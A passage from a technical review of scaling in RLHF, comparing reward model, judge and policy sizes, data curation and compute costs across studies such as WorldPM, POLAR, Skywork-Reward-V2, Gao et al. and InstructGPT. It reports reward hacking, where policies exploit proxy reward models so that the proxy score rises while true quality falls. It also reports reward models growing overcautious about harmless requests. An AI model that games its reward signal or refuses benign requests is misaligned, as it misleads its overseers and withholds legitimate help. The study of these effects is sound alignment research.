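With style controlled, the 72B model did better than the 7B model, except on GPT-4's choices, where it was still slightly behind. The reward models' behaviour in training also fits the explanation. Early in training, accuracy was 82% on pairs where the preferred forum answer was longer and 57% on pairs where it was shorter. Accuracy then held steady on the first group and kept rising on the second. The correlation between length and the model's choices tended to fall with more data and with larger models.

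The larger reward model also did better in a separate test. The team sampled 256 responses to each prompt from a 7B chat model and had each reward model choose the best. On Arena Hard, which instructs its AI judge to value concise answers, the 72B reward model's choices scored well above those of the 7B reward model. On AlpacaEval, whose instructions do not mention concision, the difference was clear only after a correction for length.

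Style explains only part of the flat trend. Controlling for style barely changed the results on the trained annotators' choices, and more forum data still did not improve any of the subjective results. Overconfident scores cannot explain this, because refitting α rescales the score differences. Wang and colleagues suspect that forum voters and the judges also disagree about other qualities, but they leave the question open.

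The same team also fine-tuned 7B and 72B models on three ordinary preference datasets, without the forum data. These runs show the effect of size more clearly because both models learned from the same comparisons. The table gives accuracy with style controlled.

| Test (7B / 72B accuracy, %) | HelpSteer2, about 7,000 pairs | UltraFeedback, about 100,000 pairs | RLHFlow, about 800,000 pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
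| Choices of Chatbot Arena users | 63.3 / 64.8 | 63.2 / 65.1 | 66.2 / 68.1 |
| Correct answers, broad knowledge (MMLU-Pro) | 63.6 / 70.2 | 65.6 / 72.4 | 68.0 / 79.0 |
| Correct answers, mathematics (MATH) | 71.0 / 69.9 | 71.8 / 72.8 | 79.0 / 79.4 |
| Harmlessness (RMB) | 72.7 / 69.4 | 69.7 / 69.6 | 62.9 / 60.5 |

Using ten times as many parameters added 7 to 11 points on knowledge but no more than two on human choices, which was less than the gain from replacing the smallest dataset with the largest. Training the 7B model on forum pairs before HelpSteer2 raised it to 64.9% on human choices, level with the 72B model without forum training. It also reached 66.5% on knowledge, closing a little under half of the gap with the 72B model.

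The harmlessness row matters most for alignment, and the 72B model did no better on any of the three datasets. When the models trained on forum data, the loss on this test fell for the 1.5B model, levelled off for the 7B and rose for the 72B. Wang and colleagues attribute this partly to requests that only sound dangerous, such as a question about weapons in a game. The reward models improved on harmful requests and then stopped improving, but they became too cautious about harmless ones. StackExchange votes probably contain little information about when a chatbot should refuse, and a larger model cannot make up for that.

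### Learning to tell policies apart

Forum votes are still human judgements, and their supply is limited. *Pre-Trained Policy Discriminators are General Reward Models* (Dou, Liu and colleagues, 2025) removes human judgement from most of the training. Its method, POLAR, first trains a reward model to recognise whether two responses came from the same policy.

One policy, A, continues a piece of text twice, giving A₁ and A₂, and another policy, B, continues it once, giving B₁. The reward model reads the text p, a reference response and a candidate, and training minimises

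−log σ( r(p, A₁, A₂) − r(p, A₁, B₁) ).

The candidate from the same policy as the reference should therefore score higher. Both policies come from a pool of 184 language models and saved checkpoints, so the developer can produce as many examples as the compute budget allows.

The justification for training a reward model to measure how policies differ is the identity behind emulated fine-tuning, which turns the difference between two policies into a reward. A model that can measure this difference has therefore learned most of what it needs. A short second stage then trains it on human preferences. People rank three responses to each of 150,000 prompts, the best one becomes the reference, and the reward model learns to score the second-best above the worst.

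For the first stage, Dou and colleagues trained five models of 50M to 1B parameters on up to 54 billion tokens and fitted the held-out loss L to the number of parameters N and to the optimal training compute C:

L = 0.9 × N^(−0.0425) and L = 2.4 × C^(−0.0342).

Both curves fit closely, with an R² of about 0.99, but are shallow. Doubling the parameters cuts the loss by 2.9%, and using ten times the compute cuts it by 7.6%. The loss measures only how well the model distinguishes between policies. The released 1.8B and 7B models lie beyond the fitted range.

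Those two models performed similarly at predicting human preferences, although training the 7B model took about fifteen times as much compute. On science and technical questions, both beat the best earlier reward model, by 24.9 and 26.2 points. Dou and colleagues report a larger difference between them when they were used to train policies, and conclude that preference tests may not measure everything that makes a reward model useful.

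POLAR-7B was also 5.8 points more accurate on average than a fine-tuned 72B WorldPM, but the test format favoured POLAR. Reward models had to choose between the second- and third-ranked responses, with the best-ranked response as a reference. The team also tested the older reward models with the reference and reported whichever result was better, but those models had never trained with one. On harmlessness, a 27B reward model scored 75.9% without a reference, while POLAR-1.8B scored 74.2% with one. Models that skipped the long first stage of training, policy recognition, were also competitive on the preference test, so that stage may account for little of POLAR's advantage there.

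### Better comparisons instead of a larger model

Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Skywork-Reward-V2*, used the standard Bradley–Terry method but improved the comparisons. They collected 40 million pairs from more than 40 public sources. Annotators checked a small share of these, using search engines and running code where necessary. Language models, whose size can be chosen separately from the reward model's, labelled more pairs after seeing similar human-checked examples. Reward models trained on the results helped filter the rest. The team then trained eight reward models, ranging from 0.6B to 8B parameters, on the 26 million remaining pairs. One experimental model also used the discarded pairs with their labels reversed.

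They used seven benchmarks because a single one can mislead. Across 31 open reward models, scores on the standard test, RewardBench, rose from about 80 to over 90 without consistently better results on other benchmarks. The table compares some of the new models with INF-ORM, the best earlier open reward model by average score.

| Reward model | Human choices (PPE) | Correct answers (PPE) | Resisting style (RM-Bench, hard) | Factuality (RewardBench 2) | Average of seven benchmarks |
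|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New, Qwen3 0.6B | 65.3 | 68.3 | 54.8 | 58.2 | 70.9 |
| New, Qwen3 1.7B | 67.6 | 70.5 | 59.7 | 65.8 | 75.2 |
| New, Qwen3 4B | 69.5 | 74.7 | 67.9 | 77.3 | 77.8 |
| New, Qwen3 8B | 70.6 | 75.1 | 70.1 | 79.8 | 79.3 |
| New, Llama 3.2 3B | 69.1 | 72.1 | 67.8 | 76.2 | 77.1 |
| New, Llama 3.1 8B | 77.3 | 83.4 | 86.5 | 84.6 | 85.8 |
| INF-ORM, Llama 3.1 70B | 64.2 | 64.4 | 54.0 | 74.1 | 73.8 |

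The 1.7B model beat the 70B model on average and on five of the seven benchmarks. In an early version of the project, an 8B model outscored the previous best 70B model after training on about 290,000 pairs. Another 12 million uncurated pairs brought no improvement over the starting reward model, so quantity alone did not produce the gain. In a smaller experiment, filtering by language models alone added 0.1 points to the average score, while human checking with the full set of tools added 3.2. Going from the 4B to the 8B Qwen3 model added 1.5 points.

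With the same data, accuracy in predicting human choices still rose with model size, by about 1.4 points per doubling from 0.6B to 8B. This is not far from the 1.8% that Stiennon and colleagues found. In the Qwen team's runs on ordinary preference data, the gain from 7B to 72B was about half a point per doubling. The datasets differ, but together the results suggest that extra size improves these predictions less once a model has several billion parameters.

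Training data makes up for small model size less well on factual knowledge. On the factuality part of RewardBench 2, a harder successor to RewardBench published in 2025, the 1.7B model scored 65.8, more than eight points below INF-ORM. The Qwen3 models' accuracy at picking the least harmful of several responses rose with each increase in size, from 69.1% at 0.6B to 75.8% at 8B. The 72B WorldPM model's poor results on harmlessness may therefore come more from its training data than its size.

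The base model's family can matter more than a doubling in size. After training on the same pairs, Llama 3.1 8B scored an average of 6.5 points higher than Qwen3 8B, but the 3B Llama model scored slightly lower than the 4B Qwen3 model. The better family at one size may therefore not be better at another.

Liu and colleagues did not train a 70B model on their curated pairs. They stopped at 8B, citing training cost and practicality, although they note the RewardBench 2 paper's finding that 70B base models give larger gains. Their comparison shows that a smaller model trained on better data can outperform an older, larger one, but not that a large model would gain less from the same data.

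### Sampling a smaller judge several times

A judge model that writes out its reasoning can reach different verdicts on the same pair of responses, so a developer can sample it repeatedly and take the majority verdict. This doesn't help with an ordinary reward model, which gives the same score every time.

Liu and colleagues list scores for J1, a set of judges released in 2025 at 8B and 70B. With one verdict per pair, the 8B judge matched 60.3% of human choices and identified 59.2% of correct answers. A majority vote over 32 verdicts raised these figures to 60.6% and 61.9%. The 70B judge reached 66.3% and 72.9% with a single verdict. If all the verdicts are equally long, 32 verdicts from the 8B judge take 3.7 times as much compute as one from the 70B judge, so the larger judge was considerably more accurate and used less compute.

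DeepSeek-GRM (2025) is a 27B judge built for repeated sampling. When an additional model, MetaRM, selected which sampled verdicts to count, the judge matched 67.2% of human choices, slightly more than the 70B J1 judge did with one verdict. But it identified only 63.2% of correct answers, almost ten points fewer than the 70B judge. The judges also differ in training, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of sampling.

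Letting one judge reason for longer is another way to use more compute on each verdict. On JudgeBench, a set of difficult comparisons, moving OpenAI's o3-mini from its low to its high reasoning setting raised its accuracy from 69.4% to 89.8% on reasoning problems and from 83.3% to 100% on coding, but only from 63.0% to 67.5% on knowledge. The Llama 8B reward model in the Skywork series scored 76.6% on knowledge without writing any reasoning. Extra compute at the time of judging evidently helps more when the judge can work out the answer than when it lacks the necessary facts.

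### Comparing the costs

The 6N and 2N rules give the compute each approach uses. The table assumes 1,000-token responses for the Skywork models and, for POLAR, a reference as long as the response. It excludes pretraining the base models and labelling or generating the data.

| Reward model | Training tokens | Training (FLOP, own arithmetic) | Scoring one response (FLOP, own arithmetic) |
|---|---|---|---|
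| WorldPM 7B | 30 billion | 1.3e21 | 1.4e13 |
| WorldPM 72B | 30 billion | 1.3e22 | 1.4e14 |
| POLAR 1.8B | 0.94 trillion | 1.0e22 | 7.2e12 |
| POLAR 7B | 3.6 trillion | 1.5e23 | 2.8e13 |
| Earlier Skywork 27B (80,000 pairs) | 0.16 billion | 2.6e19 | 5.4e13 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2 1.7B (26 million pairs) | 52 billion | 5.3e20 | 3.4e12 |

POLAR-1.8B has one-fortieth as many parameters as the 72B WorldPM, but training it took almost as much compute. Training POLAR-7B took nearly twelve times as much compute as training the 72B model, and it would have to score about 1.2 billion responses before its lower compute per response offset the difference. Generating the 3.6 trillion tokens of its training text would take another 7e22 FLOP if the policies in the pool averaged 10B parameters. Dou and colleagues acknowledge that preparing such data probably takes considerably more compute than preparing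 ordinary pretraining text.

The Skywork models also trade more training compute for less compute per response, on a smaller scale. The 1.7B model scored four points higher on average than the earlier 27B model. It took about twenty times as much compute to train, but it uses a sixteenth as much to score each response, so its total compute falls below the 27B model's after about 10 million responses. The PPO run in the earlier example had only 100,000 responses, but a service that scores 16 candidates for every request would reach 10 million after about 630,000 requests.

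A developer who also has to pretrain the base model needs far more compute for a larger one. At 20 tokens per parameter, pretraining a 27B model takes 8.7e22 FLOP, about 250 times the 3.5e20 FLOP for a 1.7B model. A developer who downloads a finished reward model only needs compute to run it, and on these benchmarks the newer small models usually take less compute and are more accurate than the 70B models they replaced. The main exception is a task that depends on the reward model's own factual knowledge, where a larger base model is more likely to be worth the extra compute.

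## Reward model size during policy training

Held-out comparisons test a reward model on responses similar to those it was trained on. During policy training, each update shifts the policy towards responses that the reward model scores more highly, so a weakness that barely affects accuracy on fixed pairs can come to dominate the run. Held-out accuracy therefore doesn't establish whether a larger reward model holds up better during policy training. Testing that requires experiments that optimise a policy against the reward model.

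### Why accuracy on fixed pairs is not enough

As an invented example, suppose one in every thousand responses from the SFT model has some odd feature, and the reward model wrongly gives every such response its top score. Only about 0.2% of held-out pairs contain one, so the error lowers accuracy by at most 0.2 points. Best-of-16 sampling would return one for 1.6% of prompts, but best-of-1,000 would return one for 63%. Reinforcement learning can produce such responses even more often, because each update makes the feature more common.

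*Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) treats overoptimisation as a mismatch in which the reward model is trained on the SFT model's responses but scores those of a different policy. Because of this mismatch, standard RLHF may miss the best policy even with unlimited comparisons. The paper's method repeatedly corrects the reward model for the policy's current responses. It reached a higher final reward with no additional data, so it may be an alternative to a larger reward model.

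Experiments confirm that a reward model's accuracy only loosely predicts the quality of the policy trained on it. Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, found only a weak positive correlation between the two, and reward models of similar accuracy could produce quite different policies. In *The Accuracy Paradox in RLHF* (2024), moderately accurate reward models produced better policies than the most accurate ones, as scored by separate high-accuracy models. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) lists three earlier studies in which more accurate reward models did not necessarily produce stronger language models.

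### Measuring overoptimisation with a gold evaluator

Measuring how true quality rises and then falls during training requires reliable judgements of many responses at many stages, which would be very expensive to get from people. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) instead treated the scores of the 6B reward model from the InstructGPT project as the truth. This "gold" model labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, always marking the one it scored higher as preferred. The team trained smaller "proxy" reward models, from 3M to 3B parameters, on 90,000 of these pairs. They then optimised a 1.2B policy against each proxy and tracked the gold score as the policy moved away from its starting point.

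They tried two kinds of optimisation, best-of-N sampling and PPO, and measured distance as d, the square root of the KL divergence. For best-of-N the divergence has an exact value, log N − (N − 1)/N, using natural logarithms. It is 1.8 for 16 samples and 5.9 for 1,000. These formulas fit the gain in gold score:

best-of-N: R(d) = d × (α − β × d)

reinforcement learning: R(d) = d × (α − β × log d)

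The coefficient α determines how quickly quality improves with distance, and β determines how strongly overoptimisation counteracts the improvement. The reinforcement learning formula probably fails very close to the starting point, where its slope becomes infinite. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-N formula using data up to N = 1,000, then found that it also predicted the results up to N = 60,000.

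One of their examples shows the failure on a single question, the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" From ten samples, the 12M proxy chose "A sponge". From a hundred, it chose a description of a tornado full of sharp debris. The proxy score rose from 0.23 to 0.90, while the gold score fell from 0.48 to −0.34. The decline is smooth only when averaged over many questions. On this riddle, with 30,000 samples, the proxy chose an answer about potholes that the gold evaluator rated above the sponge.

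### What a larger reward model changes

With best-of-N, both coefficients changed smoothly, roughly with the logarithm of the proxy reward model's parameter count. With reinforcement learning, one value of α fitted every size, and only β fell as the proxy grew. A larger proxy therefore gave about the same early improvement per unit of distance, but the policy could move further before its quality declined.

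The reinforcement learning formula peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1), where the gain is β × d. With invented coefficients of α = 1 and β = 0.5, the gain peaks at 1.36, at a KL divergence of 7.4. If a larger reward model lowers β to 0.4, the gain peaks at 1.79, at a divergence of 20. The new peak is about a third higher, but the developer has to train for longer to reach it. In a run that stops at a divergence of 3, the larger reward model adds only about 0.1 to the gain, so a developer planning a short or cautious run has less reason to pay for one.

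Gao and colleagues suggest different causes for the two coefficients. If a proxy score equals the true score plus independent, normally distributed noise, selecting for the proxy partly selects for noise. The expected share of the proxy's gain that is real is

variance of true scores / (variance of true scores + variance of noise).

When the noise variance is a third of the true variance, three-quarters of the gain is real. Such noise wastes some of the optimisation but never makes quality fall, so something else must explain the decline. The most likely cause is that the policy reaches responses unlike anything in the proxy's training data. For example, longer answers may have been better throughout that data, so the proxy keeps rewarding length after extra length has stopped helping. If so, the fall in β means larger reward models generalise better to unfamiliar responses. The experiments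 fit this explanation but don't test it directly.

A larger reward model could not make up for very few comparisons. Below about 2,000 pairs, reward models of every size did little better than chance, and larger ones did not start improving noticeably sooner. Four passes over 2,000 pairs gave no improvement in gold score over one pass, while one pass over 8,000 pairs helped substantially. Above the threshold, larger reward models generally improved faster as data increased. There was also weak evidence that reward models with the same held-out loss were equally robust, whether they reached it through size or data. If so, a fixed test is a reasonable way to choose between more parameters and more comparisons within one training method, but it is unreliable for comparing different methods.

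The design probably makes the largest proxies look better than they are. In the conference version of the paper, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2023) add that a synthetic setup can only give a lower bound on overoptimisation, and that the underestimate probably grows as the proxy approaches the gold evaluator's size. A 3B proxy and a 6B gold evaluator built on the same family of base models may share mistakes that people would notice. The setup also omits any gap between what labelers choose and what they really want, which matters a great deal for alignment.

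### Larger policies, fresh comparisons and stronger penalties

Gao and colleagues also compared the 1.2B policy with a 6B one, using a 12M proxy and then a 3B proxy. The 6B policy started with a higher gold score and gained less from optimisation. Both policies' gold scores peaked at almost the same KL divergence, with almost the same gap between proxy and gold scores, so the more capable policy did not seem to exploit the reward model's mistakes sooner. The 6B policy also had a smaller KL divergence after the same number of steps. Two sizes are too few to establish a trend, but these results give no reason to enlarge the reward model because the policy is larger.

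Collecting new comparisons during training could be worth more than either change. If a developer trains a new reward model on the current policy's responses for each of k rounds, the formula becomes

R(d) = d × (α − β × log d + β × log k),

provided that α and β stay the same in every round and the distances add up. Running every round to its own peak would then multiply the gain by k (own algebra). With the invented coefficients above, a second round adds 1.36, about three times the 0.43 from the larger reward model. This is optimistic, and Gao and colleagues expect the formula to fail when rounds become too short. A second round also needs more work from labelers, whereas a larger reward model can learn from the comparisons already collected.

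In these PPO runs, a stronger KL penalty only made training settle earlier on the same curve, much as stopping early would have done. It did not have the same effect as a better reward model. The team warns that this result may depend on the training settings.

Overoptimization also occurs without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) fitted the same reinforcement learning formula to DPO and similar methods, using GPT-4's preferences in place of a gold score. The formula fitted well, although a quadratic in d had similar error. Smaller models relied more on simple features such as length. In DPO the policy also serves as the reward model, so its size affects both roles.

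### Judges that reason before answering

The reward models in these experiments are small by 2026 standards, and they output a single score. Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, studied larger judges on creative writing, where no program can check an answer. They used only Qwen3 models.

The gold evaluator is a 32B judge fine-tuned on 21,000 pairs of Reddit stories to prefer the higher-voted story in each pair. It agreed with the votes on 79% of held-out pairs. Smaller judges, from 0.6B to 14B parameters, then learned from its labels on other pairs. "Answer-only" judges were trained with SFT to output just a verdict, while "thinking" judges were trained with GRPO to write out their reasoning first and were rewarded for reaching the right verdict.

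The team then used the judges to train policies of 0.6B to 8B parameters through online DPO. For every prompt, the current policy wrote two stories, and the judge compared them in both orders to reduce the effect of position. The policy trained on the pair unless the two verdicts cancelled out. Every ten steps, the team saved a sample of the policy's writing, which the gold evaluator later rated on the Elo scale. A lead of 400 Elo points means ten-to-one expected odds of winning.

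Thinking judges were more accurate than answer-only judges on fixed pairs at every size. Yet the answer-only judge produced the better policy in seven of the eight settings that differed only in the type of judge, the exception being the 0.6B policy. Across all eight settings, its lead averaged 107 Elo for the five best snapshots of each run, equivalent to winning about 65% of comparisons. In five of the eight, the lead exceeded the uncertainty from resampling the recorded comparisons, which does not include the variation between repeated training runs.

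A more accurate judge did not always train a better policy, even among versions of the same judge. A 4B thinking judge was 79.2% accurate after 250 training steps and 82.3% after 300, but the earlier version trained the better policy. A 4B policy also clearly overoptimised against the main 4B thinking judge. Between steps 320 and 460, its rating from that judge rose from 1,808 to 1,972, while its gold rating fell from 803 to 501.

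Raychev and colleagues do not claim to know why. GRPO rewarded only the final verdict, so the judges may have learned reasoning that worked on human stories but not on the policy's own writing. Two judges with the same error rate can also affect training differently, because a mistake on one pair may change the policy much more than a mistake on another. The two types of judge differ in both reasoning and training method, so the comparison cannot separate the two effects.

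The gold evaluator might also favour the answer-only judges, because it is itself an answer-only model from the same family. The team checked this by having a different learned judge, a 235B Qwen3 model, compare stories from the policies' best snapshots. It preferred the answer-only side in 42 of 80 comparisons (17 of 40 with 4B judges and 25 of 40 with 14B judges), which is consistent with no difference. High ratings also did not guarantee varied writing. With a 4B policy and a 4B answer-only judge, 94% of the stories from the best snapshot had the same opening line, which a human reader might have penalised long before the gold evaluator did.

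### A larger policy or a larger judge

Size had a more consistent effect than reasoning. Raychev and colleagues fitted the average rating of each run's five best snapshots to the logarithms of policy size and judge size.

| Fitted gain in gold Elo (expected win rate, own arithmetic) | Answer-only judges | Thinking judges |
|---|---|---|
| Doubling the policy | 176 (73%) | 119 (66%) |
| Doubling the judge | 136 (69%) | 116 (66%) |

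The fit explains 95% of the variation, but it uses six coefficients on only 16 runs, none repeated, and the same gold evaluator both selected and rated the snapshots. The average slope can also be a poor guide to a particular upgrade. With a 4B policy, replacing a 4B answer-only judge with a 14B one raised the rating by 163 points over 1.8 doublings, or 90 per doubling, well below the fitted 136.

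Under the per-token rules, the policy and its reference copy together use 10 FLOP per policy parameter for each response token. The judge reads every response twice, once in each order, so it uses 4 FLOP per judge parameter for each response token. The table applies these rates to the answer-only runs and excludes prompts, the few tokens in each verdict, and judge training.

| Policy | Judge | Gold Elo, five best snapshots | Training, billion FLOP per response token (own arithmetic) | Serving, billion FLOP per token (own arithmetic) |
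|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4B | 4B | 1,467 | 56 | 8 |
| 4B | 8B | 1,513 | 72 | 8 |
| 4B | 14B | 1,630 | 96 | 8 |
| 8B | 4B | 1,645 | 96 | 16 |

The 8B policy with a 4B judge and the 4B policy with a 14B judge take the same training compute and end up 15 Elo points apart. At that gap, the higher-rated policy would win about 52% of comparisons, which is far too small an advantage to rank them without repeated runs. But the 4B policy takes half as much compute to serve. At 1,000 tokens per response, the training run of about 177,000 responses takes 1.7e19 FLOP, and the 4B policy saves that much after serving about 2.1 million responses.

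Including judge training changes the compute comparison modestly. If the stories averaged 1,000 tokens, one pass over the judge's training pairs in both orders would take about 7e18 FLOP at 14B and 2e18 at 4B. The smaller policy's lower compute use would offset that difference after about 650,000 responses. If a company also had to pretrain both models in its chosen pair, at 20 tokens per parameter, the option with the 14B judge would take an extra 1.6e22 FLOP, which would be offset only after about two billion responses.

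The equality in training compute also assumes that the policy trains on every pair. When the two verdicts cancel out, the policy skips the update, but the judge has already run. If this happened to 30% of pairs, the run with the 14B judge would take 86 billion FLOP per token and the run with the 8B policy would take 77 billion. Raychev and colleagues propose no compute-optimal rule, and they caution that adding up parameter counts does not give a compute budget.

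With thinking judges, a larger judge was clearly a better choice than a larger policy. A 4B policy with an 8B judge reached 1,488, while an 8B policy with a 4B judge reached 1,402. Among the policy sizes compared, the 8B policy peaked at around step 130 and then declined, the 4B policy peaked at around step 320, and the smaller policies peaked near the end of the run. This looks like the earlier exploitation by larger policies that Gao and colleagues expected but did not find. The two results may still be compatible, because Gao and colleagues measured the peak by KL divergence and Raychev and colleagues measured it by training steps.

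Enlarging the thinking judge further brought no gain, however: the 14B version finished at 1,437, below the 8B version. Thinking judges also take more compute and time to run. If each verdict needed 1,000 tokens of reasoning about two 1,000-token stories, the judge's compute would rise by half, from 4 to 6 FLOP per parameter for each response token, and its running time would rise by more than half.

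Weakening the DPO setting that ties the policy to its reference model also had a large effect, and it took less compute than using a larger judge. The peak gold rating rose from 357 at the strongest setting to 1,122 at the weakest. These ratings come from a separate set of comparisons, so they don't convert exactly into doublings of model size, but they suggest that a developer should tune this setting before moving to a larger judge.

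All of this measures stories against a learned evaluator. The study did not systematically test helpfulness, honesty or safety.

### A 72B reward model for an 8B policy

NVIDIA's report on its reasoning models, *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025), is closer to ordinary alignment training but has fewer controls. The team trained 7B, 14B, 32B and 72B reward models on the same 82,000 comparisons, and RewardBench scores rose only from 92.0 to 95.2. As with WorldPM, the smaller reward models were more influenced by style, and the scores of policies trained on them fell more when the evaluation corrected for style. The team also found that larger reward models handled unfamiliar responses better, and chose the 72B model to train 8B and 14B policies.

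RewardBench still helped rule out poor reward models, since those with low scores usually produced poorly aligned policies, but the highest-scoring one did not necessarily produce the best policy. Even with a larger reward model, policy training was often unstable and sometimes collapsed when the prompts were unlike those in the reward model's training data, so the team used only prompts from that dataset.

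RLHF with the 72B reward model raised the 8B reasoning model's Arena Hard score for general helpfulness from 71.7 to 89.9, but lowered its score on IFEval, which checks strict instructions such as word limits, from 66.3 to 45.5. The team attributes this drop partly to the reward model encouraging qualities that people like but that conflict with exact constraints, and expects a stronger reward model to help. It instead added a training stage with a program that checks the constraints, and the IFEval score rose to over 80. For requirements that a program can verify, this takes much less compute than using a reward model above 72B.

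A reward model nine times the policy's size adds relatively little compute when the policy is a reasoning model, because the reward model normally processes only the final answer and not the reasoning before it. NVIDIA's method has no critic or reference model, so the rest of the compute is the 64 billion FLOP per token that the 8B policy uses for generation and updates. If we assume, for illustration, that the answer makes up a tenth of the tokens, a 72B reward model adds 14 billion FLOP per generated token and a 7B one adds 1.4 billion. Using the 72B model instead of the 7B one then raises the run's compute by 20%. If the reward model had to process all the tokens, the increase would be 167%.

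### When comparisons limit the gain

A reward model can only pass on what it has learned, so the number of comparisons may limit the policy however large the reward model is. Gao and colleagues could not find a clean law for the effect of data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, propose one. For M comparisons and a KL budget of K, the largest attainable gain grows roughly as

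√(min(log M, K)).

Their theory treats alignment as choosing from a large set of possible responses. The true rewards of these responses are independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. For each prompt, a random fraction p of the responses is relevant. The proof limits the gain in two ways.

The KL budget is one limit on how much training can raise the expected reward. The starting policy chooses without knowing the rewards, so its choices are average. Moving it by a KL divergence of K can raise the expected reward by at most σ√(2K). Best-of-N sampling shows why this growth is so slow. When N is large, the best of N normal draws with standard deviation σ averages about σ√(2 log N) above the mean, and choosing it requires a KL divergence of about log N.

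The number of comparisons, M, sets the other limit. M pairs contain at most 2M different responses, of which about 2pM are relevant to a given prompt. The data carry no information about any other response, so in this model its expected reward is the average. A policy can therefore do no better than pick the best of the relevant responses in the data, which gives a gain of at most σ√(2 log(1 + 2pM)). The smaller of the two limits applies. In the proof that a policy can come close to it, about √(2M) responses are ranked by comparing every pair, and the policy chooses the highest-ranked one it can reach within its budget. The same rate holds with noisy labels.

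Both resources therefore have steeply diminishing returns. If the gain were proportional to √(log M), increasing the number of comparisons from 10,000 to 100,000 would raise it by 12%, and a 41% increase would take 100 million comparisons. When the KL budget is the limit, best-of-N needs about 106 samples instead of 16 for the same 41% increase. Adding more of one resource doesn't help while the other is the limit, so Aouad and colleagues recommend setting K near log(pM). With 100,000 comparisons and p = 1% (an invented value), this gives a divergence of 6.9, which best-of-N reaches with about 2,700 samples. The figure does not carry over directly to PPO, which Gao and colleagues found uses far more divergence than best-of-N for the same improvement.

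To test the data term, the team had a 70B gold reward model label up to 300,000 pairs and trained proxies of 0.6B, 1.7B and 4B on them. They recorded the highest gold score each proxy reached with best-of-N, for N up to 8,192, and with a reweighting of sampled responses that approximates ideal reinforcement learning. With noiseless labels, √(log M), where M is the number of labeled pairs, explained 97% to 99% of the variation in these scores at every proxy size. Growth proportional to M or √M fitted much worse. Plain log M fitted almost as well as √(log M) for the 0.6B proxy with best-of-N (99.0% against 99.2%), and slightly better for that proxy with noisy labels. The evidence that scores grow slowly with data is therefore stronger than the evidence for the square root.

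The team added comparisons by adding prompts, each with 300 pairs, going from two prompts in the smallest dataset to a thousand in the largest. The results therefore show the value of covering more prompts at least as much as the value of collecting more comparisons, and labelling more pairs for the same prompts might help less. The team did not train a policy in these experiments, so it remains open whether the law holds for PPO or online DPO.

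Reward model size does not appear in the law, and in the theory no reward model can exceed the limit, whatever its size. But the theory assumes no prior information about responses missing from the comparisons. Pretraining provides some, and larger models usually gain more of it, which is the practical reason to use a larger reward model. The experiments tested the shape of the curve separately for each proxy, so they don't show how much this information helps. They do suggest that once a developer has many thousands of comparisons, collecting more of the same kind is a poor substitute for it.

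## Policy size in training from human preferences

A larger policy takes more compute to train and, unlike a larger reward model, more compute for every answer it later gives. The benefit of using a larger policy is hard to measure because it is usually better before alignment training begins. Developers can compare the finished policies to decide which one to serve, and compare how much each policy improved to judge whether the training was worth its compute at that size. The best size can differ between the two comparisons.

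### A small trained model against a large untrained one

The best-known result in favour of small policies comes from the InstructGPT project. Ouyang and colleagues trained policies of 1.3B, 6B and 175B parameters from GPT-3 base models, then had labelers compare responses to prompts from customers whose data they had excluded from training. Labelers preferred the trained 1.3B policy to the 175B base model, which has 135 times as many parameters, even when the base model's prompt included examples of following instructions.

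Pretraining the 175B model took 3,640 petaflop/s-days. Supervised fine-tuning took another 4.9, and PPO took 60, which is 1.6% of the pretraining compute. Ouyang and colleagues concluded that investing in aligning existing models was more cost-effective than training larger ones.

Most of those 60 petaflop/s-days probably went to processing pretraining examples, which were included to limit the alignment tax. The run covered 256,000 responses and mixed in eight pretraining examples for each one. If every example filled the model's 2,000-token context, the 6N rule gives about 50 petaflop/s-days for the pretraining text alone. Mixing in this text doubled the running time, a smaller increase than in compute.

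The small policy took far less compute. By the 6N rule, 3,640 petaflop/s-days corresponds to about 300 billion tokens of pretraining. Training a 1.3B model on the same amount of text takes 27 petaflop/s-days, and the same PPO run adds less than one. The model labelers preferred therefore took roughly 130 times less compute to train, and it takes 135 times less to serve.

Ouyang and colleagues limit the claim to their own customers' tasks. About 57% of the prompts were open-ended writing and brainstorming, and about 18% were classification and question answering, where a large model's knowledge probably matters more. Most prompts came from users of earlier InstructGPT models, which favours the trained policies, but the results changed little on prompts written for GPT-3.

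The result compares a trained model with an untrained one, so it doesn't imply that small policies gain more from training than large ones. The 175B policy also gained a great deal, with labelers preferring its responses to those of its own base model 85% of the time, and 71% of the time when the base model's prompt included examples. Suppose a model's rating rises by 40 points for every tenfold increase in size, and alignment training adds 90 points at any size (both numbers are invented). A trained 1.3B policy would then beat a 175B base model, even though training helped every size equally.

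### Gains and losses at three sizes

Benchmark scores show more clearly how the trained InstructGPT policies compared. All three policies trained with the same 6B reward model and a 6B critic, which makes the comparison cleaner. Each cell in the table gives scores for the base model, the policy after PPO, and the policy after PPO with pretraining text mixed in, in that order.

| Test | 1.3B | 6B | 175B |
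|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA: true and informative answers (%) | 19.3 / 52.4 / 28.5 | 18.6 / 57.4 / 46.4 | 25.1 / 75.2 / 68.9 |
| HellaSwag: choosing a sensible continuation (%) | 54.9 / 50.7 / 55.2 | 67.3 / 64.6 / 69.0 | 78.1 / 74.3 / 80.7 |
| SQuADv2: reading comprehension (F1) | 52.0 / 45.4 / 45.5 | 58.7 / 47.4 / 47.2 | 64.3 / 43.7 / 59.9 |
| DROP: reasoning about a passage (F1) | 17.7 / 14.7 / 14.7 | 20.0 / 12.3 / 10.6 | 27.5 / 13.1 / 15.2 |
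| French to English translation (BLEU) | 30.7 / 19.9 / 25.8 | 35.0 / 25.2 / 30.4 | 38.9 / 24.2 / 34.3 |

F1 and BLEU measure how closely the words of an answer match a reference answer.

TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, is the closest of these to alignment, and larger policies gained more on it. PPO alone added 33 points at 1.3B, 39 at 6B and 50 at 175B. With pretraining text mixed in, the gains were 9, 28 and 44 points. The 1.3B policy trained with this mix gave true answers slightly less often than its base model, and its whole gain came from giving more informative answers.

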